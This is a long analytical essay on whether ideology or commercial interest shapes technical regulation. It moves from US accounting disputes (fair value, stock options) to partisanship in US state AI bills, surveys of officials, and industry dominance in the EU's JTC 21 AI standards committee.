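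Averages can't show whether ideology still matters once money and other differences are taken into account, so Bischof and colleagues also ran a regression. Leaving the control variables unnamed, it is

Speaks = β₀ + β₁I + β₂(I × S) + β₃F + β₄(F × S) + β₅S + controls + error

"Speaks" equals 1 if a member criticised fair value accounting in a given period and 0 if not. I is the member's ideology score, F is the finance measure from the table, and S is 0 in fall and 1 in spring. The terms with S are zero in fall, so the effect of ideology is β₁ in fall and β₁ + β₂ in spring. The controls include seniority, a seat on the subcommittee that held the hearing, and conditions in the member's district.

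The estimates are 0.508 for β₁ and −0.362 for β₂, so the coefficient on ideology in spring is their sum, 0.146. Of two members who differed only in ideology, with scores of 0.1 and 0.6, the more conservative one was about 25 percentage points more likely to speak in fall (0.5 × 0.508 = 0.254) but only about 7 points more likely in spring (0.5 × 0.146 = 0.073). Finance money had no measurable effect in fall. In spring, a member whose finance measure was 10 points higher was about 3 percentage points more likely to speak.

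Bischof and colleagues' estimates suggest that the effect of finance money rose in spring to about the same size as that of ideology, but did not clearly exceed it. This is weaker than their conclusion that special interests are the dominant force once a debate turns technical. One standard deviation, a typical gap between two members, is 0.523 for ideology and 24.7 points for finance money. Multiplying each by its spring effect gives about 7.5 percentage points in both cases. The same calculation gives between 4.6 and 6.5 points for the three other measures of financial interest they tried, such as how much a member's donors stood to gain from the new rule.

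Ideology's effect also shrank partly because fewer members spoke, 27% in fall and 12% in spring. When an outcome becomes rarer, its predictors tend to have smaller effects in percentage points. This can't be the whole explanation, because the effect of finance money grew, and Bischof and colleagues got nearly the same results with a logit model, which is better suited to rare outcomes.

### What else changed between fall and spring

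The comparison works only if conservatives went quiet because the debate had become technical. But a national election took place in November 2008, and a Democrat replaced a Republican as president in January. A conservative who attacked bailouts in October was speaking to voters who were about to choose, and may have gone quiet later because the campaign was over. Bischof and colleagues acknowledge this incentive, and it fits their theory if ideology is partly a signal to voters. The number of observations in the regressions also implies that 13 of the 89 members who spoke only in fall had left the House by spring, so they could not have joined the later debate.

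The method also assumes that commercial pressure stayed about the same, but it probably did not. Banks and insurers launched a "Fair Value Coalition" in late February 2009, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Pulliam and McGinty counted 31 firms and trade groups in the coalition in their Wall Street Journal article, *Congress Helped Banks Defang Key Rule*. The 31 organizations spent $27.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter, on this and other issues, and gave $286,000 to members of the committee pressing FASB. If the banks lobbied harder in spring, their allies in Congress would have spoken up more even if the debate had not changed.

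Commercial ties also influenced politicians in the fall, during the loudest and least technical part of the crisis. In *The Political Economy of the U.S. Mortgage Default Crisis*, Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2010) found that members of Congress who received more money from the financial industry were more likely to vote for the bailout, and that conservatives responded less to such pressure. This influence appeared in votes for the bailout rather than in statements about accounting, so a count of those statements misses it.

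The hearing is a further complication. Speeches and hearings supplied 41% of the statements in spring but 14% in fall. Members who sit on financial committees attract more money from finance, and a hearing gives them an occasion to talk. The regression controls for subcommittee membership but constrains its effect to be the same in both periods. If membership mattered more in the period of the hearing, as seems likely, some of that difference would appear as an effect of finance money.

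Bischof and colleagues coded the content of fair value statements only for fall 2008, and inferred from the setting of the spring debate that it was technical. The opening of the March hearing was more mixed. Kanjorski called the subject technical and complex, but he also said that the rule had worsened the economic crisis. Scott Garrett, the senior Republican, explained how forced sales push prices down and lead to more forced sales, a point that anyone worried about their savings could follow.

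There were only 17 newcomers in spring, so a few unusual members could also move the averages a lot. The gap in finance money is too large to be explained by chance alone, since a rough 95% range for the newcomers' average runs from 25% to 60%, well above 16%. But 17 people are weak evidence for a general claim about how politicians behave.

### The weaker result on stock options

The stock option dispute provides only a weak second test. Across all House members, the effect of ideology on support did not differ significantly between the two bills. A difference appears only among the 62 members who sponsored one bill but not the other, and it is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%.

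The 41 members who joined for the second bill had an average score of 0.187, compared with 0.413 for the 21 who dropped out. Bischof and colleagues describe the newcomers as more liberal, which is true relative to the dropouts, but the newcomers were, if anything, slightly to the right of the House as a whole, which averaged 0.138. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that many liberals joined to rein in executive pay.

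The evidence that the debate had changed is also modest. Bischof and colleagues compared 69 press articles about options from the four months before the first bill with 69 from the four months after. The share that mentioned liberal themes such as excessive pay rose from 26% to 38%, an increase of eight articles. Two-thirds still mentioned the concerns of industry. The second bill also differed from the first, so a member might have signed it as an acceptable compromise without caring much about either ideology or donors.

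Ties to technology firms predicted sponsorship of both bills about equally well, even when executive pay became the issue. Together, the disputes suggest that ideological politicians step in mostly when a topic is "hot", while those with commercial ties are involved throughout. Sextroh describes the results in nearly these terms in *Why Politicians Actively Intervene in Accounting Regulation*. This pattern fits the data better than one in which ideology and money simply replace each other.

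Both cases were also unusual. Bischof and colleagues picked them because ideology plausibly mattered there and many politicians took part, and they acknowledge that most accounting debates stay among experts. They did find 49 bills between 1993 and 2018 that proposed an alternative accounting treatment, so Congress does interfere from time to time. Still, two famous disputes can show only that ideology sometimes enters a thin political market, not how often it does.

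### Did the pressure change the rule?

After politicians and interest groups took part in the fair value dispute, the banks got a result they wanted. At the hearing, Gary Ackerman, a New York Democrat, told FASB's chairman, Robert Herz, to finish the new rule within three weeks, and Herz agreed. Pulliam and McGinty reported that, according to Wells Fargo, the rule added $4.4 billion to the bank's capital in one quarter.

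Yet FASB was already working on the subject, and the SEC's staff had recommended in December that it reconsider how companies record such losses. In February FASB expected to finish its review by the end of June. Herz later said that FASB had merely moved the matter up its agenda. IAS Plus' *FASB chairman's comments on mark-to-market* (2009) quotes his testimony that it is not a standard setter's job to dampen the economic effects of honest reporting. Congress clearly got the banks a rule change about three months sooner. It is harder to say whether it also got them a more generous rule, without knowing what FASB would have written by June.

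### Ideology among specialists

If ideology plays a role only when non-experts can follow the argument, it should have little influence on people who understand the subject well. In *Political Ideology Shapes Reporting Regulation*, Becker, Daske and colleagues (2025) studied one such group, the five commissioners who run the SEC. Between 2007 and 2012, the commissioners considered whether to let American companies replace US accounting rules with the international ones that about 160 countries use, an issue on which few voters have ever had an opinion.

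The commissioners still divided by party. Republicans wanted to let companies choose between the two sets of rules. Daniel Gallagher, a Republican, recalled thinking, "What harm is an option?" Democrats saw the international rules as a form of deregulation because they leave more to a company's judgment. Luis Aguilar, a Democrat, warned that such discretion can make fraud easier to commit and harder to prove. The SEC never reached a final decision.

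This split doesn't show in the voting record, since the commissioners voted unanimously to publish all three main documents in the process. They disagreed over details, such as whether a company that switched early should keep publishing some figures under the old rules. That requirement would have made it easier to turn back but made switching less attractive. Becker and colleagues found the split by reading speeches and transcripts and interviewing 14 former officials, including four commissioners and one chair.

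This evidence has gaps too. The study uses party as a stand-in for ideology, and its interviews were held in 2019, at least seven years after the events. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC for most of the period, declined to take part. The financial crisis also gave the SEC more urgent work. And some of the Democrats' doubts had little to do with markets. Aguilar pointed out that the SEC could intervene with FASB if it had to, but would have little say over an international board. A conservative could easily share that worry.

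Even so, the study is evidence against the idea that technical difficulty removes ideology from a debate. Difficulty probably keeps out people who lack the means to learn the subject. Commissioners had staff to explain it and a duty to decide, so they could take part with little effort, and they brought their political views to the debate. They were also political appointees, chosen under a rule that no party may hold more than three of the five seats, so engineers on a standards committee may behave differently.

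### What it would take to carry the finding over to AI

A comparable study of AI would need a rule where the same legislators could take part before and after the debate changed character. Researchers would have to code what people said in both periods, preferably without knowing the speakers' party, rather than assume from the dates that one period was technical. They would also need to track lobbying in each period, because a surge in lobbying can be mistaken for a change in the debate.

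DW-NOMINATE, an ideology score, rates members of Congress mainly on their views of the government's role in the economy. That suited bank bailouts very well, but a legislator's view of AI may depend on something else, such as national security or child safety. Similar scores exist for state legislators, but there are no roll-call votes for the engineers who draft test methods or the companies that answer consultations, so researchers would need another measure of their ideology.

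Donations were easy to interpret in the accounting disputes because firms in each industry mostly wanted the same thing. Banks wanted looser rules on losses, and technology firms wanted to keep stock options out of their expenses. AI companies do not always agree with one another, so a researcher who added up all donations from "the technology industry" could find no effect on a bill simply because two groups of donors wanted opposite things. The researcher would have to establish each firm's position before counting its donations.

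Bischof and colleagues also studied only politicians. Their data cover which House members spoke about FASB's rules, but not who advised FASB's staff or sat in its meetings. Much of the writing of AI rules happens in similar meetings, without legislators present.

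## Do AI bills divide legislators by party when the consequences are in view?

US state legislatures are the closest AI counterpart to the accounting disputes, because their members have voted on many AI bills and have ideology scores much like DW-NOMINATE. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) covers 32 final-passage roll calls from 2019 to 2022. The paper describes its data as over 1,700 votes, but its regressions use 3,003, counting each legislator's vote on each bill. The smaller figure matches the number of votes on consumer protection alone.

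### How far apart the parties voted

Parinandi and colleagues scored each roll call by how differently the two parties voted. A common way to do this is to subtract one party's margin from the other's and halve the result:

party difference = |(D_yes − D_no) − (R_yes − R_no)| / 2

Each term is a share of that party's votes. If 90% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans vote yes, the margins are 0.8 and −0.2, and the score is 0.5. The score is 0 when the parties vote alike and 1 when they vote as opposing blocs.

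The formula in the article's footnote differs slightly in that it removes the minus sign from each party's margin before subtracting. With that formula, the same vote would score 0.3, and a perfect party-line vote would score 0, the same as a unanimous one. This may be a misprint, but if it isn't, the scores don't reflect the division in the most partisan votes.

Taken at face value, the scores show that AI votes were on average about as partisan as votes on other subjects. But their partisanship rose faster, by about 0.08 a year, and by 2022 the average AI vote divided the parties more than the average vote overall. The evidence for a trend is thin, because there were only about eight AI roll calls a year, the estimate is only just statistically significant, and Parinandi and colleagues say they have no strong theory to explain it.

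### Consumer protection and other AI bills

Two coders then classed a bill as consumer protection if its text mentioned protecting the public from misuse of AI, prohibiting illegal discrimination or using AI to promote equal opportunity. Eighteen bills qualified, including one on how Colorado's agencies use facial recognition. Many of the other 14 promoted economic growth. A Utah bill, for example, set up AI partnerships between universities and companies.

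The regressions estimate how a legislator's party and ideology changed the chance of a yes vote. Ideology scores run from about −3 (most liberal) to 3 (most conservative). The table gives results in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets, from a model with a separate baseline for each state.

| Type of bill | Votes | One point more conservative | Republican rather than Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|
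| Consumer protection | 1,710 | −8.5 (1.2) | −15.8 (2.9) |
| Other AI bills | 1,293 | −1.7 (1.3) | +1.8 (2.8) |

A Republican with an ideology score of 1 would be about 33 points less likely to support a consumer protection bill than a Democrat with a score of −1, 16 because of party and 17 because of ideology. On the other bills, the two would differ by less than 2 points.

Most Republicans still voted for consumer protection bills. Holding ideology and other factors constant, the predicted chance of a yes vote was 99.8% for a Democrat and 84% for a Republican. Both figures are high because bills that reach a final vote usually pass.

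The evidence that the two kinds of bill differ is stronger for party than for ideology. In a logit model, the ideology coefficient is −0.562 (standard error 0.215) for consumer protection bills and −0.400 (standard error 0.264) for the other bills. Only the first is statistically significant, but the difference between them is well within the margin of error. The party coefficients, −2.725 and 0.434, are much too far apart for chance to be a likely explanation.

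The sorting also adds some noise. Two of the 18 consumer protection bills, Washington's SB 5092 and SB 5693, were state operating budgets that happened to contain AI provisions. Parties often split over budgets for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Why this is a partial test

These results resemble the accounting finding that ideology matters most when a debate is about consequences. But neither group of bills is technical in the way a dispute over confidence intervals is. One of the "other" bills called for a computer science curriculum in Mississippi that included AI, a proposal any legislator can understand. Ideology probably mattered little there because few people of any ideology object to teaching children about computers.

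Parinandi and colleagues also have no measure of donations, so they can't show whether commercial ties became more important where ideology mattered less. Roll-call votes are weak evidence of participation because voting takes a legislator almost no effort once the bill is on the floor, unlike the speeches and sponsorships in the accounting study.

Introducing an AI bill is closer to participation in that sense. States under full Democratic control were no more likely to introduce AI bills. They were somewhat more likely to pass AI laws, but that result is significant only at the 10% level. A legislature's average ideology predicted neither introduction nor passage. States where Donald Trump did better introduced fewer bills, and high unemployment and inflation were associated with fewer bills and fewer laws. Parinandi and colleagues suspect that legislators in hard times did not want to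 be seen promoting a technology that voters associate with losing jobs.

### How a bill becomes partisan

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, propose four triggers that bring party loyalties into a debate: how people define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who takes part, and which existing policy area the bill becomes attached to. Political scientists call such areas policy subsystems. Each one, such as criminal justice or insurance, has its own experts, lobbies and party positions.

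AI can fit into many subsystems, so a bill's backers can choose its subject to place it in one where they expect less resistance. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". It differs from the better-known practice of venue shopping, in which campaigners choose the institution that will decide.

Their clearest example is HB 118, a 2019 Idaho bill on software that courts use to assess the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Representative Chaney, a Republican, sponsored the bill.

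The bill's backers first defined the problem as racial bias. At a committee hearing, Representative Hartgen denied that such bias existed. A representative of criminal defence lawyers objected for a different reason, arguing that the cash bail system was the real injustice and that the bill would delay its reform. Chaney and his allies then emphasised transparency instead, pointing out that nobody outside the companies could see how much weight the software gave each factor.

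The policy tool changed too. The original bill required proof that the software was free of bias, and opponents questioned whether anyone could provide it. Legislators removed this requirement but kept a duty to make the records public, with no exception for trade secrets.

Jeff Clayton, the most active outside participant, played a central part in drafting and amending the bill. He ran the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers whose members lose business when risk assessment software helps courts release defendants without bail.

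Finally, the bill moved to a different policy subsystem when a representative of the American Civil Liberties Union described a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of an algorithm in Medicaid decisions. Legislators who had opposed the bill became interested because it now seemed to be more about government software in general than about crime. The bill had only narrowly left committee, but the legislature passed it unanimously.

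The case partly fits the accounting pattern. An argument about race, which everyone could follow, endangered the bill, while a drier argument about trade secrets helped a commercial interest get what it wanted. But transparency isn't a difficult idea, and the bail insurers were involved from the start. Idaho's legislature was also overwhelmingly Republican, so a unanimous vote there is weaker evidence of agreement between the parties than it would be in an evenly divided state.

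Two Colorado bills divided legislators differently. In 2021, SB 169, which required insurers to test their use of AI for discrimination, passed on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for large exemptions, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. A year later, Republicans split on SB 113, which restricted facial recognition in policing and schools. Six academics supported that bill and only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security industry association and one from Clearview AI, a young company that sells the technology.

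Jacobson and colleagues credit the academics and the decision to cover schools and police in the same bill. The lack of an established industry opposed to the bill may have mattered at least as much. Republicans had both ideological and commercial reasons to oppose the 2021 bill, and we can't tell from the party-line vote how much each mattered.

Bipartisan agreement can also be shallow. In 2019 Illinois legislators of both parties backed a law requiring employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to review interview videos. In 2021 a small bloc of Republicans opposed an amendment requiring employers that relied only on AI to choose interviewees to report the applicants' race, even though it contained no penalties. Some Republicans may have accepted the first law because it implicitly approved the use of AI in hiring, and some Democrats may have accepted it because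 they hoped for stronger rules later.

All four cases ended in enacted laws, so they can't show how often party conflict kills an AI bill.

### What officials say in surveys

In December 2021 Jacobson and colleagues also emailed a questionnaire to 7,355 state legislators. They received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of just under 2%. About two-thirds of the respondents were Republicans, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

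The parties mostly agreed on broad questions. 65% of respondents wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference by party, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. But the survey had so few respondents that the margin of error on that six-point gap is about 16 points, so it could easily have missed a moderate disagreement.

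The parties differed more on what government should do. Formal regulation was supported by 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans, and most Republicans preferred lighter oversight. Republicans also ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did among groups worth listening to. Both parties ranked academics similarly on specific questions about ethics or security.

In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) also found that Democrats and Republicans expected similar effects from AI on most questions, but that Democrats supported more of the proposed policies. They surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and a separate sample of 504 in 2023, after ChatGPT's release.

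Agreement that government should regulate AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The gap between the parties halved, from 32 points to 16, but the narrowing was not statistically significant in the regression, which used the full five-point scale of answers. The samples also contained different people, so some of the change may come from who responded.

The party gaps were largest on policies that the parties fought over before AI. Hatz and colleagues measured agreement on a scale from −2 to 2. Democrats' estimated support was higher than Republicans' by about 1.7 points for a universal basic income and 1.3 for higher corporate taxes, but only 0.6 for rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair. These gaps are double the reported party coefficients (−0.859, −0.659 and −0.307) because the study coded Democrats as 0, independents as 1 and Republicans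 as 2. On stricter data privacy there was no significant difference. Officials seem to have relied on their existing ideology where it gave them a ready answer, and to have disagreed less on other questions.

Most of these local officials did not expect to make decisions about AI soon, and more than half felt too poorly informed to do so. Their answers are better evidence of first reactions than of how they would vote after months of lobbying.

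### Government and opposition

A party's attitude to AI may also depend on whether it is in power. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, examined 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments from January 2023 to April 2026. They used a language model, without giving it the speakers' parties, to identify 5,317 speeches about AI and work and code whether each presented AI as a threat, an opportunity or both. A researcher also coded 538 speeches and agreed with the model about 98% of the time on whether a speech concerned AI and work.

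Among speeches with a clear position, about nine in ten from the radical left described a threat to work. Liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical right parties mentioned opportunities in 80% to 86% of theirs, and social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally. The radical right's position is surprising because earlier research found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for radical right parties.

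Ideology predicted what parties said about AI and work far better than how often they discussed it. In the fair value dispute, ideology helped to predict both who spoke and what they said.

Chueri and Törnberg also found that, within the same party family, governing parties were more likely to describe AI as an opportunity and favour investment, while opposition parties tended to describe it as a threat and favour regulation. This difference remained after allowing for country and year. Governments have reasons to sound confident because they are responsible for economic growth and often buy AI systems themselves, whereas opposition parties can warn about lost jobs without having to find a solution.

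This explanation competes with the ideological one because it predicts that a party will change its tone when it enters or leaves office, even if its beliefs stay the same. A researcher who studied only one period could mistake the effect of holding power for the effect of ideology. Chueri and Törnberg's comparison is descriptive and doesn't show how taking office changes a party. Researchers would need to follow the same parties through changes of government to find that out.

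The American state votes don't fit this rival account well. Democrats controlled the legislatures behind 17 of the 18 consumer protection bills, so Republicans were mostly in opposition. Under this account they should have leaned toward regulation, but they were the ones who resisted it. A minority party's habit of voting against the majority's proposals doesn't seem to explain this, because Republicans showed no clear reluctance to support the 14 other bills, ten of which also came from Democratic legislatures.

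In Washington, ideology is harder to separate from support for the government. Republicans have held the presidency and both chambers of Congress since January 2025, so a Republican who speaks well of AI may be expressing a belief in free markets or defending the government's record.

### Laws and sponsors since 2023

Nearly all the votes that Parinandi and colleagues studied took place before ChatGPT's release. The laws states have passed since then give a rougher picture, because a list of laws doesn't show who voted for them.

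In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the conservative-leaning think tank Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) counted 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025 that deal with AI in some way. Of these, 82 laws in 38 states address deepfakes, and many of those laws target sexual images of children or of adults who did not consent. Only 33, in 12 states, contain rules specifically for companies that develop or deploy AI, and a few of those states were Republican.

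The count doesn't quite establish Hayden's conclusion that Americans are reaching a consensus on AI. A party that controls a legislature can pass a law without any votes from the other side, and most bills never become law. In 2025, states enacted 136 of 1,136 AI-related bills.

Republican states legislate on AI too. According to Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI*, New York introduced the most AI bills in 2025, but Texas passed the most. The content of the laws can still follow party lines. Colorado and Texas both legislated against algorithmic discrimination but disagreed about what counts as discrimination. Colorado's 2024 law requires developers and deployers to reduce the risk of it. Texas's 2025 law bans the use of AI to discriminate, but specifies that a worse outcome for a protected group is not enough by itself to prove intent. Democrats also disagreed among themselves.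 Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, asked legislators to rework their law, and they postponed its enforcement.

In the clearest recent federal roll call, the House passed the Take It Down Act of 2025 by 409 votes to 2. The act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Everyone could see who was being harmed, and neither party had a reason to defend the people responsible. This suggests that visible consequences lead to an ideological split only when the parties also disagree about whether government should step in.

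Sponsorship of AI bills is sometimes bipartisan and sometimes partisan. Jacobson and colleagues list 13 AI-related bills from the 2023–2024 Congress that had bipartisan support, on subjects such as deceptive election material and labels for AI content. By contrast, Chueri and Törnberg point to a 2026 bill for a moratorium on new AI data centres from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, two of the most left-wing members of Congress. Some Republicans also support regulation. When the party was divided over preemption, the displacement of state laws by federal law, Senator Marsha Blackburn drafted a bill that would let states adopt stronger protections for children and consumers.

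### What the public thinks

All of the votes, speeches and surveys above come from officeholders. Party differences among ordinary voters don't always match those among their representatives.

Polls generally find that most Americans want AI regulated. Jacobson and colleagues' review of this research suggests that Democrats are more supportive of government regulation, although supporters of both parties share many worries, such as data security and bias in hiring. In a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, Democrats were also more supportive of developing AI, but party was not significantly associated with how important people thought it was to govern the technology. Research from 2025 finds that the views of the parties' supporters on AI governance are diverging.

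Policing is the oddest case. Among the state legislators, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits. Yet a 2025 study of the public found Democrats more willing to support police use of AI for controversial purposes such as predicting crime, even though they trusted the police less. The wording of the legislators' survey may partly explain the difference. Its question mentioned that civil rights groups believe these systems increase arrests in minority neighbourhoods, and arguments about race divided the parties most reliably in the state debates.

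## Who writes the European and international technical standards for AI?

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, transparent and open to human oversight, but legislators left much of the detail to a committee that has no legislators on it. This committee, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), was set up in 2021 by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, and it has to turn the Act's requirements into instructions that engineers can follow.

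### From request to citation

The process starts with the European Commission, which in May 2023 asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. It left out ETSI, the third European standards body, where companies can be direct members. A year earlier the Commission had complained that multinationals held more votes at ETSI than the bodies representing everyone else, according to *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025), a doctoral thesis based partly on attending meetings of JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI.

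The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies, so a company's expert normally takes part by joining one, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France. The expert can then help draft standards in JTC 21's five working groups. Each national body agrees on its country's position in a "mirror committee", and a head of delegation takes that position to JTC 21's plenary meetings. Most decisions require consensus, which Gornet's interviewees described as support from about two-thirds and no sustained opposition. A few people with a reasoned objection can therefore hold up a text for a long time.

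According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the Commission checks whether a draft could qualify as a harmonised standard before it goes out for public comment. Once the standard is finished, the Commission decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal. Member states and the European Parliament can object.

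| Step | What happens | What a participant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | A national body registers the expert | Usually an annual fee, though academics and small firms are exempt |
| Drafting | Working groups meet online and go through comments | Between two hours a week and a full-time job |
| National position | Each mirror committee agrees a line | Membership in that country |
| Plenary | Delegations meet in person for about three days every few months | Travel money and a place in a delegation or accredited group |
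| Public enquiry | Anyone in a member country can comment | Time, and enough expertise to follow the draft |
| Approval | National bodies vote, with votes weighted by country | A say in a national body |

EU law also gives four accredited organisations, which represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small firms, a right to take part without joining a national body. The EU helps to fund them. Gornet writes that EU rules gave them voting rights, but *Bias baked in*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, states that they have no vote.

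### The international committee

JTC 21 often starts from texts that others have written. Under an agreement between CEN and ISO, ISO usually has priority when both want to cover the same subject. According to December 2023 figures cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, 35% of CEN's standards were direct adoptions from ISO, and 81% of CENELEC's came from its international counterpart, the IEC.

For AI, these texts come from SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC subcommittee. When Corporate Europe Observatory investigated, a Huawei research executive chaired SC 42, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. The accredited European groups have no automatic seat on SC 42, but one of Gornet's interviewees estimated that about 80% of JTC 21's experts also work in it.

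The overlap led to a long dispute over quality management. An expert who worked in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large US technology firms pushed hard for JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that a Microsoft employee had edited. Opponents pointed out that it covers how an organisation runs itself, while the AI Act regulates products. The European Commission also objected, explaining in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that the standard addresses risks to the organisation, whereas the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights.

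The argument delayed the work by more than a year. JTC 21 agreed to go through the international text line by line and keep what fitted, then wrote its own standard, EN 18286. This is the standard the Commission cited in October 2026. ISO/IEC 42001 also went out for adoption in Europe, but ETUC notes that it does not cover all the Act's requirements for quality management.

Unusually, outsiders can compare what one side reportedly wanted in this case with what it got. The companies were well placed in both committees but did not get their way on the main point, probably because the Commission would not have cited their preferred text.

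### Counting the members

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled one for its January 2025 investigation. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added others they described as members, and found a few more through conference profiles.

| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
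| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |
| Total | 143 | 100% |

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which had only one representative. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four. National committees look similar, with company representatives making up 56% of the French AI committee, 50% of the British one and 58% of the Dutch one, according to Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*.

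Consultants have more reason than most to report their membership online, because they sell their knowledge of standards. This creates at least one bias in who reports, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect any. One of Gornet's interviewees also complained that some people promote their role on social media without ever taking an active part.

In its reply, the European Commission said that more than 200 experts were registered. If the total was exactly 200, the count missed 57 people, and the true share of companies and consultancies could be between 39% and 68%. But the Commission did not dispute that industry had a majority, which it called "a functional feature of standards which are highly technical". It added that civil society was much better represented than in work on other product safety rules.

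Gornet had a better source, the membership list of the working group on foundational and societal aspects, and looked up the employer of each of the 218 members. Almost a third worked for transnational companies. About three-quarters came from private bodies, but this category includes consumer groups and think tanks, so the figure isn't comparable with the 55% in the table. France supplied 49 members, almost twice as many as Germany. The accredited and other partner organisations had 12.

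More recent figures are less detailed. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to ETUC. The committee's task group on inclusiveness presented a survey there on members' nationality, gender, interests and experience, but ETUC's newsletter does not give the results.

All these figures count registered members, most of whom write nothing. One of Gornet's interviewees thought about fifteen people were active across all the working groups. An officer of a national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. With so few authors, a group with 9% of the members could write much of a standard or none of it.

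### Working inside the committee

Gornet and the sociologist Hélène Herman interviewed 16 members of JTC 21 between April and October 2024. They chose people from large technology firms, small companies, universities, consumer groups and public authorities, and all 16 mentioned industry's strong presence.

Large companies work in teams. Many have a chief standardisation officer or equivalent, who decides which drafts matter and how the company's experts should vote. One company employs full-time standards specialists who each cover several subjects and draw on colleagues' knowledge. Others send engineers to work on a single standard.

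A company with offices in several countries can also place people in several delegations. One interviewee told Gornet that when they presented a proposal, seven people from different countries objected within ten seconds, and that all seven had the same team leader. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory nearly the same story, so both accounts may come from one person. But other members described similar behaviour in both investigations, including Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC. Such coordination is hard to prove because speakers give their name and country but do not have to name their employer, and consultants do not have to name their clients.

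Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. A head of delegation has to present the position that the national committee agreed, which limits the role's formal power. But the head has often helped to form that position, and can defend it with more or less enthusiasm.

Academics and campaigners have fewer people and less money. The owner of a small company told Gornet that one working group took 300 hours a year. Following everything in both JTC 21 and SC 42 could mean 11 hours of meetings a week, some late at night in Europe because SC 42's secretariat is in the United States. Academics have to apply for travel grants they may not get. The work also does little for a university career, because standards carry no authors' names. One expert from a nonprofit waited nine months for access to the documents.

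Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, identified much the same barriers before the AI Act passed: the time involved, the complexity of the process and industry dominance. The evidence was thin, partly because members' names were secret, which made them hard for Galvagna to find. At a workshop for civil society groups, few participants knew enough about standards to contribute with confidence. Galvagna proposed funding more kinds of organisations and creating a central hub to help them.

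The groups that do get in have some influence. A civil society representative told Gornet that their strategy was to "contribute, contribute, contribute" and to concentrate on a few drafts, such as the one on risk management. These groups also ally with academics and small companies.

### Expertise or cost?

The Commission's explanation for industry's majority has some merit. Companies know which tests they can run and how their products work in practice, and some of Gornet's interviewees outside the large firms agreed that standards need this perspective. The Commission also told the Copenhagen plenary that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise.

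Gornet's interviews suggest that expertise does not decide who takes part, since AI specialists often don't run the committee. National bodies accept almost anyone who pays the fee or qualifies for an exemption. One interviewee had met people who joined a group on natural language processing to find out what the field was. Company specialists often knew the procedures better than the technology. Several computer scientists felt unqualified to write standards, and some got bored with arguments over wording.

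Paid time and knowledge of the procedures therefore seem to matter at least as much as knowledge of AI. In the inequality pB + V > C, C is the cost of taking part. A large company can easily cover it, and it is lower for each additional standard because the company's staff already know the rules. A university researcher has to learn them alone, on top of a normal job.

Cost can't be the whole explanation either. Many large European companies could afford to send people but don't, and Gornet's interviewees attribute this to managers who want a return within a quarter or a year. Fees are probably a minor obstacle, since academics are exempt and still make up a small share of the members. On balance, cost is still a better explanation than expertise, because industry's expertise is a good reason to include it but doesn't explain why so few others take part.

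A direct test would be to pay more outsiders to take part and see whether they do. The Commission already funds some of them, and civil society's share has reportedly grown. But AI interests consumer groups and unions more than most software does, so the funding may not explain the growth.

### Fundamental rights as an engineering problem

Harmonised standards used to deal mainly with product safety, where legislators could settle the political question by setting a numerical limit. Galvagna gives the example of boats, for which EU law sets the maximum noise in decibels and leaves engineers to work out how to stay below it. The AI Act is the first law to use such standards for fundamental rights, and it contains few numerical limits. For example, it requires the risk that remains after a company has taken precautions to be "acceptable".

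Suppose a hiring system wrongly rejects 5% of qualified men and 9% of qualified women. If the law limited the gap to 2 percentage points, engineers would only need to agree on how to measure it. Without a legal limit, the standards committee can choose one, and so decide how much unequal treatment to allow. Or it can tell each company to set its own limit, write it down and test against it. A company that chose 5 points would comply, because the system's gap is 4 points.

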